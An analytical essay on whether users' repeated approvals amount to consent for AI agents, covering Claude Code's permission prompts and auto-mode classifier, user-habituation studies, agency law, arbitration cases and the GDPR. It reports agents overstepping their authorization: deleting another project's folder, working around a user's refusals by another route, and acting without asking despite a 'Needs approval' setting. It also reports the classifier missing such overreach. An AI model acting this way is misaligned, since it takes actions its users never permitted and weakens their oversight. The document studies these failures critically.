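A careless click on a cookie banner usually does little harm, but approving a coding agent's permission prompt can let the agent delete files or send a company's data to another computer. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that works on a programmer's own machine, where it edits files and runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Ruth is fictional, but Claude Code's users have gone through a sequence much like hers, and Anthropic has published figures on most of the steps.

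### Who chose each step

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls this default safe but notes that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users could reduce the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing an allow-rule that let a type of command run without a prompt, or skipping permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had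 skipped the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users chose all of this, but they may not have realized how much they were allowing. Someone who writes a rule allowing Python after approving ten test scripts is probably thinking of test scripts, though the same rule also covers a script that empties a folder.

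In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block riskier actions, such as most shell commands. The classifier is itself an AI model. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. Users had to turn auto mode on themselves, and in doing so they handed over the job of approving actions.

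On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on several paid plans. It switched people who had never set a default and told them through a notice in the product. Those who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch. Anyone could change modes with a keyboard shortcut, and large organisations kept the old default for the time being. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps, which have many users who don't program.

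| Step | Who chose it | Who reviews a risky action |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every file change and command | Anthropic | The user |
| "Don't ask again" and allow-rules | The user | Nobody, if the permission covers it |
| Skipping all permission checks | The user | Nobody |
| Auto mode as an option (March 2026) | The user | The classifier |
| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code (August 2026) | Anthropic, unless the user changed it | The classifier |
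| Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps (announced October 2026) | Anthropic, unless the user changes it | The classifier |

The series of acceptances has a gap at the August step. Users who turned on auto mode in March delegated approval to the classifier, but those who saw a notice in August and kept working may have been content with the change or may have dismissed the notice the way people close cookie banners. The law sometimes treats a failure to object as agreement. But Hurd requires a decision and Dougherty requires behaviour that expresses one, and continuing to work is weak evidence of either.

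The old default left every decision with the user, so Anthropic needed no permission to impose it, even though users hadn't chosen it. Anthropic has to pick some default, but the new one moves decisions away from people who may not have noticed.

### Whether users were really deciding

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that many users had stopped reviewing the prompts. Users approve 97% of them, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March, had reported 93%. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are routine and a person who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97%.

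Users are much less compliant about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes. So they don't approve everything, although the two figures measure somewhat different things. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way, whereas there is rarely much to dispute in a request to list the files in a folder.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, whatever the tester clicked.

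Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier let through. Using both to check every command would therefore have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

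Anthropic commissioned and published this study to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm, and being paid to complete a session gave them a reason to keep clicking. The decline over a session looks like habituation, but it could also be that the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Developers protecting their own files would presumably do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about six in ten.

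Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

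Some prompts tell users too little to judge what they are approving, even if they read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it authorizes any code in the file, which the prompt does not show.

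### Inattention or a different way of supervising

In February, Anthropic had described its users more favourably. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company analysed millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

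The researchers think users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If the researchers are right, a good part of the move toward automatic approval comes from people who have seen the agent's work and decided to trust it, which is what a defender of accumulated consent would hope to find. Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a human to approve every action, and should ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

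Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt because they take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect people gradually discovering the settings, since the product required manual approval by default. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these interruptions may have had nothing to do with whether Claude had permission. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without any interruption.

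Watching also works better for some tasks than others. Programmers can test code and usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Ruth, for example, could watch her assistant compare insurance policies for an hour without knowing when to stop it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found no sign that those who give agents more freedom make up for it with other precautions. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Careful code review didn't carry over to action approval either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of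 action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't all count against Anthropic's reading, since 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Many people probably supervise the overall direction of the work while barely looking at individual permissions.

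Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish habit from earned trust in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

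Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. That inference is doubtful, because part of the point of trusting a colleague is that you can check her work less. The researchers also had no measure of the code's quality, and the makers updated the agents during the study, so the reviewers may have been responding to better code.

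In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners asked about permission requests said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others clicked through because they had a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns software makers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A record of 200 clicks on "allow" might come from a user who had learned to trust the agent or from one who was tired of being asked, and the company can't tell which from the clicks alone. Including refusals, interruptions and corrections would make the record more informative, because they suggest that the user was paying attention.

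### The difference between safe and authorized

Anthropic's experiment supports the conclusion that, for clearly dangerous commands, the classifier is safer than a tired user clicking through prompts. The gap is large enough that the conclusion holds even with considerable doubt about the testers. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier is safer than an alert user. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

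Even if the actions the classifier lets through are safe, the user may not have authorized them. An action is safe if it is unlikely to do serious harm, and authorized if it falls within what the user has permitted. An agent that tidies a folder nobody asked it to touch may do no harm, but it has gone beyond its permission. A user can also knowingly authorize a harmful action, such as deleting her only copy of a file. Auto mode sometimes puts safety ahead of authorization. For example, it blocks attempts to send private code or passwords outside the user's organisation, and a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

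Anthropic tried to make the classifier check whether an action is authorized as well as whether it is dangerous. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't permit a repair. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project) doesn't permit a mass deletion of branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine.

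The classifier often fails at this point. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier. For instance, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without mentioning that this might involve overwriting the project's history. The engineers could not find a fix that did more good than harm. Woodard raised the same difficulty about the friend in the summer home.

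*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that records the limits of each permission a user gives and asks again when an agent exceeds them. The paper replays 50 real work sessions from six developers and identifies 291 actions that exceeded an earlier permission. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while auto mode stopped six (2.1%). In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary operation on local files.

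The 2.1% figure is not an error rate for auto mode, because Li and colleagues were testing their own system against their own definition of a limit. A developer who lets an agent write in one folder may not mind if it writes in another. They also point out that auto mode has a different purpose, judging whether an operation is inherently risky. Still, the result shows that a system can be good at stopping dangerous commands but rarely detect when an agent exceeds its permission.

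Refusals raise the same question of scope. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and did the job another way. That was helpful if the practitioner objected only to a particular command, but it ignored the refusal if the objection was to what the command would achieve. Auto mode makes this more common by design, because Claude normally responds to a block by looking for another approach.

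A user who deliberately turned on auto mode can reasonably answer much of this by saying that she authorized whatever the classifier allows, like the diner who orders the chef's menu. That seems right for routine work inside her project. It is less convincing for a deletion in another project, which she had no particular reason to expect. The argument is also harder to make for someone whom Anthropic switched to auto mode in August and who never considered the matter.

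For that user, the better argument is that she is safer with the classifier than approving actions herself. This is close to Raz's view that an authority gains its legitimacy by serving people well, and it may be a good reason for the default. But the argument doesn't rely on her earlier acceptances, and it hardly could, because Anthropic justifies the change by saying that many of them involved no real review. The company already gives some of them little weight. In auto mode, it sets aside any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, even though the user wrote the rule herself, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

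### Prompts that lead to actual decisions

Much of the trouble may come from the design of the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a preview of the changes would. Choosing "Always allow" then spares her further prompts but also quietly extends what she trusts the agent to do.

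ConLeash offers a middle option. A user can always allow an email tool to send files from one folder to one recipient, without always allowing everything the tool does. Li and colleagues had 16 people try both kinds of prompt. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when it came with such limits, and in 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The sample is tiny and the researchers were testing their own design, but the result makes sense, because a standing permission is easier to give when you can see its limits. The result also helps the case for accumulated consent, because a user with five limited permissions could probably describe what they add up to, which Ruth could not do by December.

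*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary users. It reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

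That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. People seem able to make real decisions about an agent's actions when the prompts are few and readable.

Another group set four rules before the day began. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who approved everything individually. The reason was mostly that they didn't use the rules to settle anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then said yes to two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. (Yan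 assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random.)

Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 had the user's approval. Yan counts them as overreach because they fell outside the assigned task. But if the test is consent, many were probably authorized. The original request limits what the assistant may do without asking, but a person who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "allow" has extended that limit herself. She may regret the purchase or have clicked too quickly, but the prompt showed her what she was buying and what it cost.

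All of this depends on the prompt appearing when the user has asked for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, before Anthropic extended auto mode to its other apps. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking. In one test it created an email draft and, when the researchers asked why, replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool completely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could not withdraw an old session's access to a folder from within the app.

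A user who selects "Needs approval" has said that she wants to decide each time, so her past approvals can't replace asking her again. This applies even to drafting an email, which is harmless, and even though asking for a draft may well imply permission to create one.

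## The Disney+ claim and agents that click for their users: how far an acceptance reaches

In 2024 Disney argued that a man could not take it to court over his wife's death because he had once signed up for a trial of Disney+. His wife, Kanokporn Tangsuan, was a New York doctor with a severe allergy to nuts and dairy. In October 2023 she ate at an Irish pub at Disney's Florida resort, where, according to the lawsuit, the waiter assured her several times that the food was safe. She collapsed about 45 minutes after the meal and died in hospital.

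Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the pub and Disney's parks company on behalf of her estate. WGCU's *Disney backtracks on request to toss wrongful death suit over Disney+ agreement* (2024) reports that Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. The Disney+ terms that Piccolo accepted in 2019 required arbitration for "any dispute between You and Us" except small claims. He had accepted similar terms on Disney's website in September 2023, when he bought tickets for the trip. Disney called it "immaterial" whether he had read the terms.

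The ticket purchase was Disney's better argument, since it at least concerned the same holiday. Piccolo's lawyers replied that the company was trying to stop 150 million subscribers from ever bringing a wrongful-death case before a jury. They added that the claim belonged to Tangsuan's estate, which had accepted no terms and did not exist when Piccolo accepted his.

Disney withdrew its request in August 2024 after a public outcry, six weeks before the hearing, so no court ruled on it (Marcelo, 2024, *Disney recalibrates legal strategy for allergy-death lawsuit*). Mascaro points out in *Is Reading the Fine Print Enough?* that Disney said it was waiving its right to arbitration, which means it still maintained that it had one. Piccolo permanently dropped the suit on 27 February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Widower Drops Suit Over Food Allergy Death at Disney World*). His lawyer would say only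 that the case "has been resolved", which leaves open whether there was a settlement (Allergic Living, *Lawsuit Against Disney Dropped in Doctor's Food Allergy Death*).

Other courts have since ruled on the point about the estate. A man died while riding in a rideshare vehicle in Chicago, and on 24 September 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let Uber use its user agreement to block his widow's lawsuit, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *Uber can't use widow to block suit over husband's expressway death*. The widow had her own agreement with Uber, but it did not apply to the estate's claims, according to Law360's *Ill. Justices Say Uber Can't Arbitrate Wrongful Death Suit*. Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says* describes a similar federal ruling about an injured passenger who had no Uber account and whose wife had ordered the ride. Both rulings limit whom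 an acceptance can bind, but they don't settle how far it binds the person who gave it.

### A food order and a car crash

Georgia and John McGinty were less fortunate. In March 2022 their Uber driver ran a red light, and both of them broke bones in the crash. When they sued, Uber pointed to terms that someone had accepted on Georgia's phone in January 2022. The couple believed their daughter, a minor, had accepted them while following a food delivery on the phone as her parents packed.

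The trial judge let the lawsuit go ahead because the terms did not clearly tell Georgia that she was giving up her right to go to court. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *McGinty v. Jia Wen Zheng* (2024) and sent the couple's claims against Uber to arbitration.

This is less of a stretch than Disney's argument, because Georgia used one app for both food and rides, and the terms specifically mentioned accidents and personal injuries. The court also left several questions about the clause's reach to the arbitrator, as the terms required, including whether the daughter's age mattered and whether the clause applied to John.

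The couple's lawyer told Legal Dive that they would ask the court to reconsider and, if it refused, appeal to the state's Supreme Court. No later ruling appears to have changed the result. The opinion is not a precedent for other cases. The lawyers complained to Law&Crime that the clause seemed to have "an infinite reach". Uber replied that Georgia herself had agreed to its terms multiple times.

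She had accepted an earlier version in April 2021, which expressly waived a jury trial for both sides, and the court mentioned this in support of its decision. But the newer terms replaced the older ones. Uber argued that the old terms would apply if the new ones failed, and the court did not need to decide that. When a customer accepts successive versions of a contract, the latest normally governs, and the earlier acceptances are at most evidence of what she knew. That gives little support to a defender of accumulated consent, who needs the earlier acceptances to count together with the latest.

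### Why a click can bind someone who understood nothing

American courts generally ask whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its online terms and whether the customer did something that signalled agreement. Uber's screen easily passed both tests. It announced that the terms had changed, linked to them in bright blue, and blocked the app until the user responded. It also had a box to tick below the links, beside the words "I have reviewed and agree to the Terms of Use".

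A screen like this gives the user what lawyers call inquiry notice, meaning enough information to prompt a reasonable person to look further. If she doesn't look, she can't later escape the contract by saying she never read it. The test is whether she had a fair chance to read the terms, even if she never understood or opened them.

This makes sense because a company can see a click but not what the customer was thinking. If not reading were an excuse, the most careless customers would have the best defence, and a bank could not rely on a signed mortgage. This reasoning is weaker when a company knows that hardly any of its customers open the terms.

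In McGinty, the court repeats the principle that waivers of fundamental rights must be "knowing, intelligent, and voluntary", then finds the waiver valid because the wording was clear. Clear wording lets a reader know what she is giving up, but it doesn't inform someone who hasn't read it. The screen also included a confirmation that the user was at least 18. If the parents are right about who clicked, that confirmation was false, and so was the statement that the user had reviewed the terms.

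The terms Ruth accepted in January would probably pass the same test. They may determine where she can sue the company and how much she can claim. But a different body of law governs whether the assistant had authority to choose her insurance.

### What an agent may infer from past approvals

Agency law covers people (agents) who act for others (principals), such as an employee who orders supplies or a broker who sells a house. Agency law is the strongest legal model for accumulated consent because it lets authority grow out of conduct over time. American judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law, and the McGinty court quotes it at length.

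An agent has actual authority to take an action when, at the time of acting, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to take it. She may draw reasonable inferences from the instructions and the circumstances. Reservations that the principal keeps to herself don't limit the agent's authority. If the instructions are ambiguous, the agent may act on a reasonable reading of them, even if the principal meant something else.

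Authority can also come from repeated acquiescence. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, a principal who doesn't object to a series of acts by an agent indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. A bookkeeper who has paid the gardener every month, with the owner's knowledge, may pay him again next month. So the law already accepts a form of accumulated consent that doesn't require express acceptance.

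Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe. Suppose a shop owner privately tells her manager never to order more than $1,000 of stock, but lets suppliers think the manager can order whatever the shop needs. A supplier who accepts a $3,000 order can hold the owner to that order. The supplier's belief has to come from something the owner said or did, so the manager's own word is not enough.

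Finally, a principal can ratify an unauthorized act afterwards, by approving it or by knowingly keeping the benefits. The law then treats the act as if she had authorized it from the start. She has to accept or reject the whole transaction, and she generally needs to know the material facts. The Restatement (Third) makes an exception for a principal who knows she is missing some of the facts and approves anyway, because she has accepted the risk, much like someone who knowingly skips the terms of service.

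The McGinty court applied these rules to a child's click. Georgia had let her daughter use the phone, described her as "capable", and said that she often ordered food. The court thought this supported an inference that the daughter had knowingly acted on her mother's behalf. That inference seems generous. The app wouldn't work until someone accepted the terms, so the daughter could reasonably think her mother wanted the pop-up gone, but it is much less obvious that she could think her mother wanted to give up a jury trial.

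### How Ruth's approvals fare

Imagine that Ruth had given the same permissions to a human secretary. Agency law would treat them roughly as follows.

| What the secretary does | Does Ruth's authority cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sends routine replies | Yes, Ruth said so |
| Pays household bills of up to $200 | Yes, Ruth said so |
| Pays a $400 plumber's bill after Ruth removes the cap | Yes, even if Ruth was thinking only of heating |
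| Picks an insurance policy and pays the premium | Probably, unless there was reason to know that Ruth would object |
| Picks a new doctor | Yes, though this doesn't cover agreeing to treatment |
| Switches insurers again next year without asking | Doubtful, since Ruth has approved this only once |
| Accepts a contract on behalf of Ruth's husband | No, unless he has given someone authority to do it |
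| Sells Ruth's car | No |

The insurance policy is the hardest case. Ruth told the secretary to pick one, which implied permission to pay for it, regardless of the cap on bills. But a secretary who had read Ruth's letters to her doctor might well know that Ruth wanted to keep him. If so, choosing a policy that excluded him and not telling her could exceed the secretary's authority.

Ruth may have ratified the choice soon afterwards. When she approved a search for a new doctor, she already knew that the policy excluded her old one, and she kept the policy. She seems to have approved it knowing the most important fact. It would look less like approval if she thought it was too late to cancel, or if the secretary had taken a commission from the insurer without telling her. She can't ratify things she has never heard about by being generally content in December.

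This mostly favors a defender of accumulated consent. A court would probably find that a secretary in the assistant's position had authority for nearly everything the assistant has done. It wouldn't matter that Ruth answered each prompt in a few seconds, as long as the secretary could reasonably take her answers seriously. But a secretary who noticed that Ruth said yes to everything without looking up would have less reason to rely on her answers, and the company that runs an assistant can often see how quickly its users click.

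Past approvals also extend authority only to similar acts. Years of approved bill payments can authorize an agent to pay the next bill, but not to sell the car. People who want to hand over their affairs as a whole can sign a general power of attorney, which gives someone else broad authority to act for them. Ruth signed nothing like that, and agency law has no rule that turns half a dozen narrow permissions into a general power.

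The law of agency also protects principals. Ruth could withdraw the secretary's authority at any time, even if she had promised not to. Outsiders might still rely on that authority until they learned of the change. Human agents owe their principals loyalty, and some reformers would extend this duty to the companies behind AI assistants.

### Who agrees when software clicks

Unlike a secretary, an AI assistant is not a legal person. The official commentary to the Restatement (Third) describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This could leave users worse off, because a principal can argue that her agent went beyond its instructions, whereas someone who uses a tool normally answers for what she does with it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, also allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

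European law keeps more of the protection that agency law offers, according to Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*. The AI has no legal personality there either, but its acts generally bind the user only within the authority she gave it, unless apparent authority applies. If it exceeds clear instructions, the tool's provider may be liable for the harm. Rida also describes a digital identity wallet the EU is introducing, which could carry a certificate that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person. A shop could check the limit before accepting an order, instead of guessing what the user wanted.

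Such limits matter more as agents gain access to people's accounts. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes how users can now let agents compare products, fill in forms, draft replies and arrange bookings inside their existing accounts. Rida distinguishes agents that prepare a decision for the user to confirm, agents that carry out routine tasks within set limits, agents that buy or sign on the user's behalf, and agents that handle the whole process of comparing, booking and paying. In 11 months, Ruth's assistant went from the first kind to something close to the last.

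Connecting an account usually enables an agent to do much more than the user has asked for. An assistant that can send Ruth's email could, for example, accept an offer to settle a legal dispute. She hasn't authorized that, just as someone who hands a valet her car keys hasn't authorized a road trip. But the person who receives the email sees a message from Ruth's own address, and a shop sees her account and her saved card. Connecting an account may therefore reach further than any other click she makes, because it gives outsiders good grounds to believe that the agent speaks for her.

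Agents could also make acceptances better informed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents could compare the standard terms of different services, which people almost never do. Ruth would benefit if her assistant told her about the clauses that mattered. If it read them, said nothing and clicked "I agree", she would know no more than before, but the law might still treat her as informed. Agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what her agent learns while working for her, and a court could extend that rule to software.

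### When the website objects

An agent may also need permission from someone other than its user. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, the agent needed permission from both the customer and Amazon. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law.

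The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site, with the assistant's help. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

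On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling sent the case back to the district court.

The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers at all, so it didn't need to decide whose permission Perplexity required, and it did not hold that a user's permission is enough. The ruling covers only the anti-hacking laws and the way Comet works, so a court might treat an agent that connects to Amazon from its maker's own servers differently. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor, notes in comments on McCarthy's article that this leaves the users' own position unclear. Someone who sends an agent to shop for her may be breaking her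 contract with Amazon.

Pattison and colleagues think the user's permission should normally be enough. They argue that a representative needs no separate right, because she is exercising the right of the person she represents. This is persuasive for ordinary shopping. If Ruth may buy a kettle on Amazon, it is hard to see whom she wrongs by having software buy it. But some permissions are personal. A student entitled to sit an exam can't send someone else, and a website may have let Ruth in on the understanding that she would do the clicking herself.

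Zhang and Xu propose a compromise. Websites would have to admit agents that met certain standards, such as having the user's explicit authorization, keeping records that others can check, and stopping when the user withdraws permission. They could turn away the rest. Zhang and Xu support the idea with an economic model and illustrative simulations, but it hasn't been tested in real disputes. It does allow for Ruth being able to waive only her own objections. Amazon's objections may deserve real weight if agents overload its servers or make fraud harder to detect, but they deserve less if Amazon mainly wants to protect its own shopping assistants from competition.

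### Legally bound without having granted power

Under agency law, a person can be bound by something she never authorized. Suppose Ruth's secretary signed her up for an insurance policy that Ruth had expressly ruled out, and the insurer had good reason to think the secretary could act for her. A court could hold Ruth to the policy, because otherwise the insurer would suffer for a mistake that Ruth's own conduct had encouraged. The secretary would still have wronged Ruth and might owe her compensation. The court would have decided who bears the loss, without finding that the secretary had any right to choose the policy.

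The notice-and-assent test does something similar for companies that rely on clicks. If Disney had won, Piccolo would have had to take his claim to an arbitrator. But that wouldn't mean he had decided who should judge a case about his wife's death when he signed up for a month of Disney+.

A defender of accumulated consent can reply that the two are closer than this suggests. Adults know that clicks have legal consequences, they click anyway, and everyone benefits when people can rely on one another's signals. On Dougherty's view, consent is outward behaviour, so the law is right to focus on what people do. This is a good argument for holding people to ordinary bargains, where they can roughly foresee what they are giving up. It is weaker as a defence of a continuing power to make decisions for someone, because legitimacy, as Simmons understands it, requires that the power stay within the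 terms that person freely accepted.

Whether a user has authorized her agent is a separate question from how a company treats the agent's actions. A customer who deliberately tells her agent to shop on Amazon has given it real authority to act for her, even if Amazon's terms forbid agents from shopping there. If an insurer holds Ruth to a policy she had ruled out, she may owe a year's premiums, but her assistant gains no right to choose her next policy.

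## Article 22 of the GDPR: a law that lets people consent to automated decisions

American courts can hold people to terms they never opened, but European data protection law is stricter about letting software make important decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids such decisions, with an exception for people who explicitly consent to them. The GDPR's conditions for consent make it very hard to combine someone's earlier agreements to other things into explicit consent.

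### The ban, its exceptions and the rights that survive consent

The ban covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. A film recommendation would be too trivial to count.

An organisation may still make such a decision if:

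1. the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
3. the person has given explicit consent.

To base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. A contract is not enough, so an insurer that wanted software to price policies from medical records would normally need the customer's explicit consent.

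A person who consents to an automated decision keeps at least the rights to have a human at the organisation step in, to state her point of view, and to contest the decision. The same rights apply when the organisation relies on a contract instead of consent. By contrast, Georgia McGinty's click took away her access to a court.

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the ban with human dignity and the idea that nobody should be a mere object of a machine's decision. If that is the ban's purpose, it makes sense that people can agree to an automated decision without giving up the right to challenge it.

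### Why small consents don't add up

Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation must be able to prove that the person consented. Article 22 also requires the consent to be explicit, which regulators take to mean an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a clear sentence.

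Suppose Ruth lived in Germany and the company behind her assistant argued that her acceptances, taken together, were consent to automated decisions about her affairs. It would run into several of these conditions:

- **Specific.** Sending replies, paying bills and picking a policy are separate purposes. Adding them up produces a list of three purposes, and "running my affairs" is not on it. That purpose would probably be too vague even if the company had asked about it directly.
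- **Informed.** Ruth would have to know what she was agreeing to when she agreed. No prompt told her what her permissions would make possible in combination.
- **Unambiguous.** Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Someone who sees a notice about a new default and carries on working has not consented in this sense.
- **Freely given.** She must be able to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. If a company bundles purposes that it could have asked about separately, the GDPR presumes that the consent was not free.

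Withdrawing consent affects only future decisions. Ruth could stop the assistant from choosing her next insurer, but the choice it made in November would remain lawful if her consent was valid at the time.

These conditions still allow lasting delegation. A customer can agree once to let her bank decide all her credit applications automatically, and that consent could cover many decisions over several years, but the bank has to ask for it in those terms. The GDPR requires permission for a particular kind of decision, which is different from an attitude to automation in general. Repeated acceptances therefore don't replace that permission, although half a dozen spread over a year may well show a more settled attitude than one ticked box, as a defender of accumulated consent might argue.

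How far Article 22 applies to an assistant like Ruth's is also unsettled. Its drafters were thinking of organisations that make decisions about people, whereas her assistant makes decisions on her behalf and at her request. An insurance contract clearly has legal effects for her, so the article's wording may still cover this case. Even if it doesn't, its conditions are a useful standard for what a company should have to show before claiming that a user agreed.

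### Consent between unequal parties

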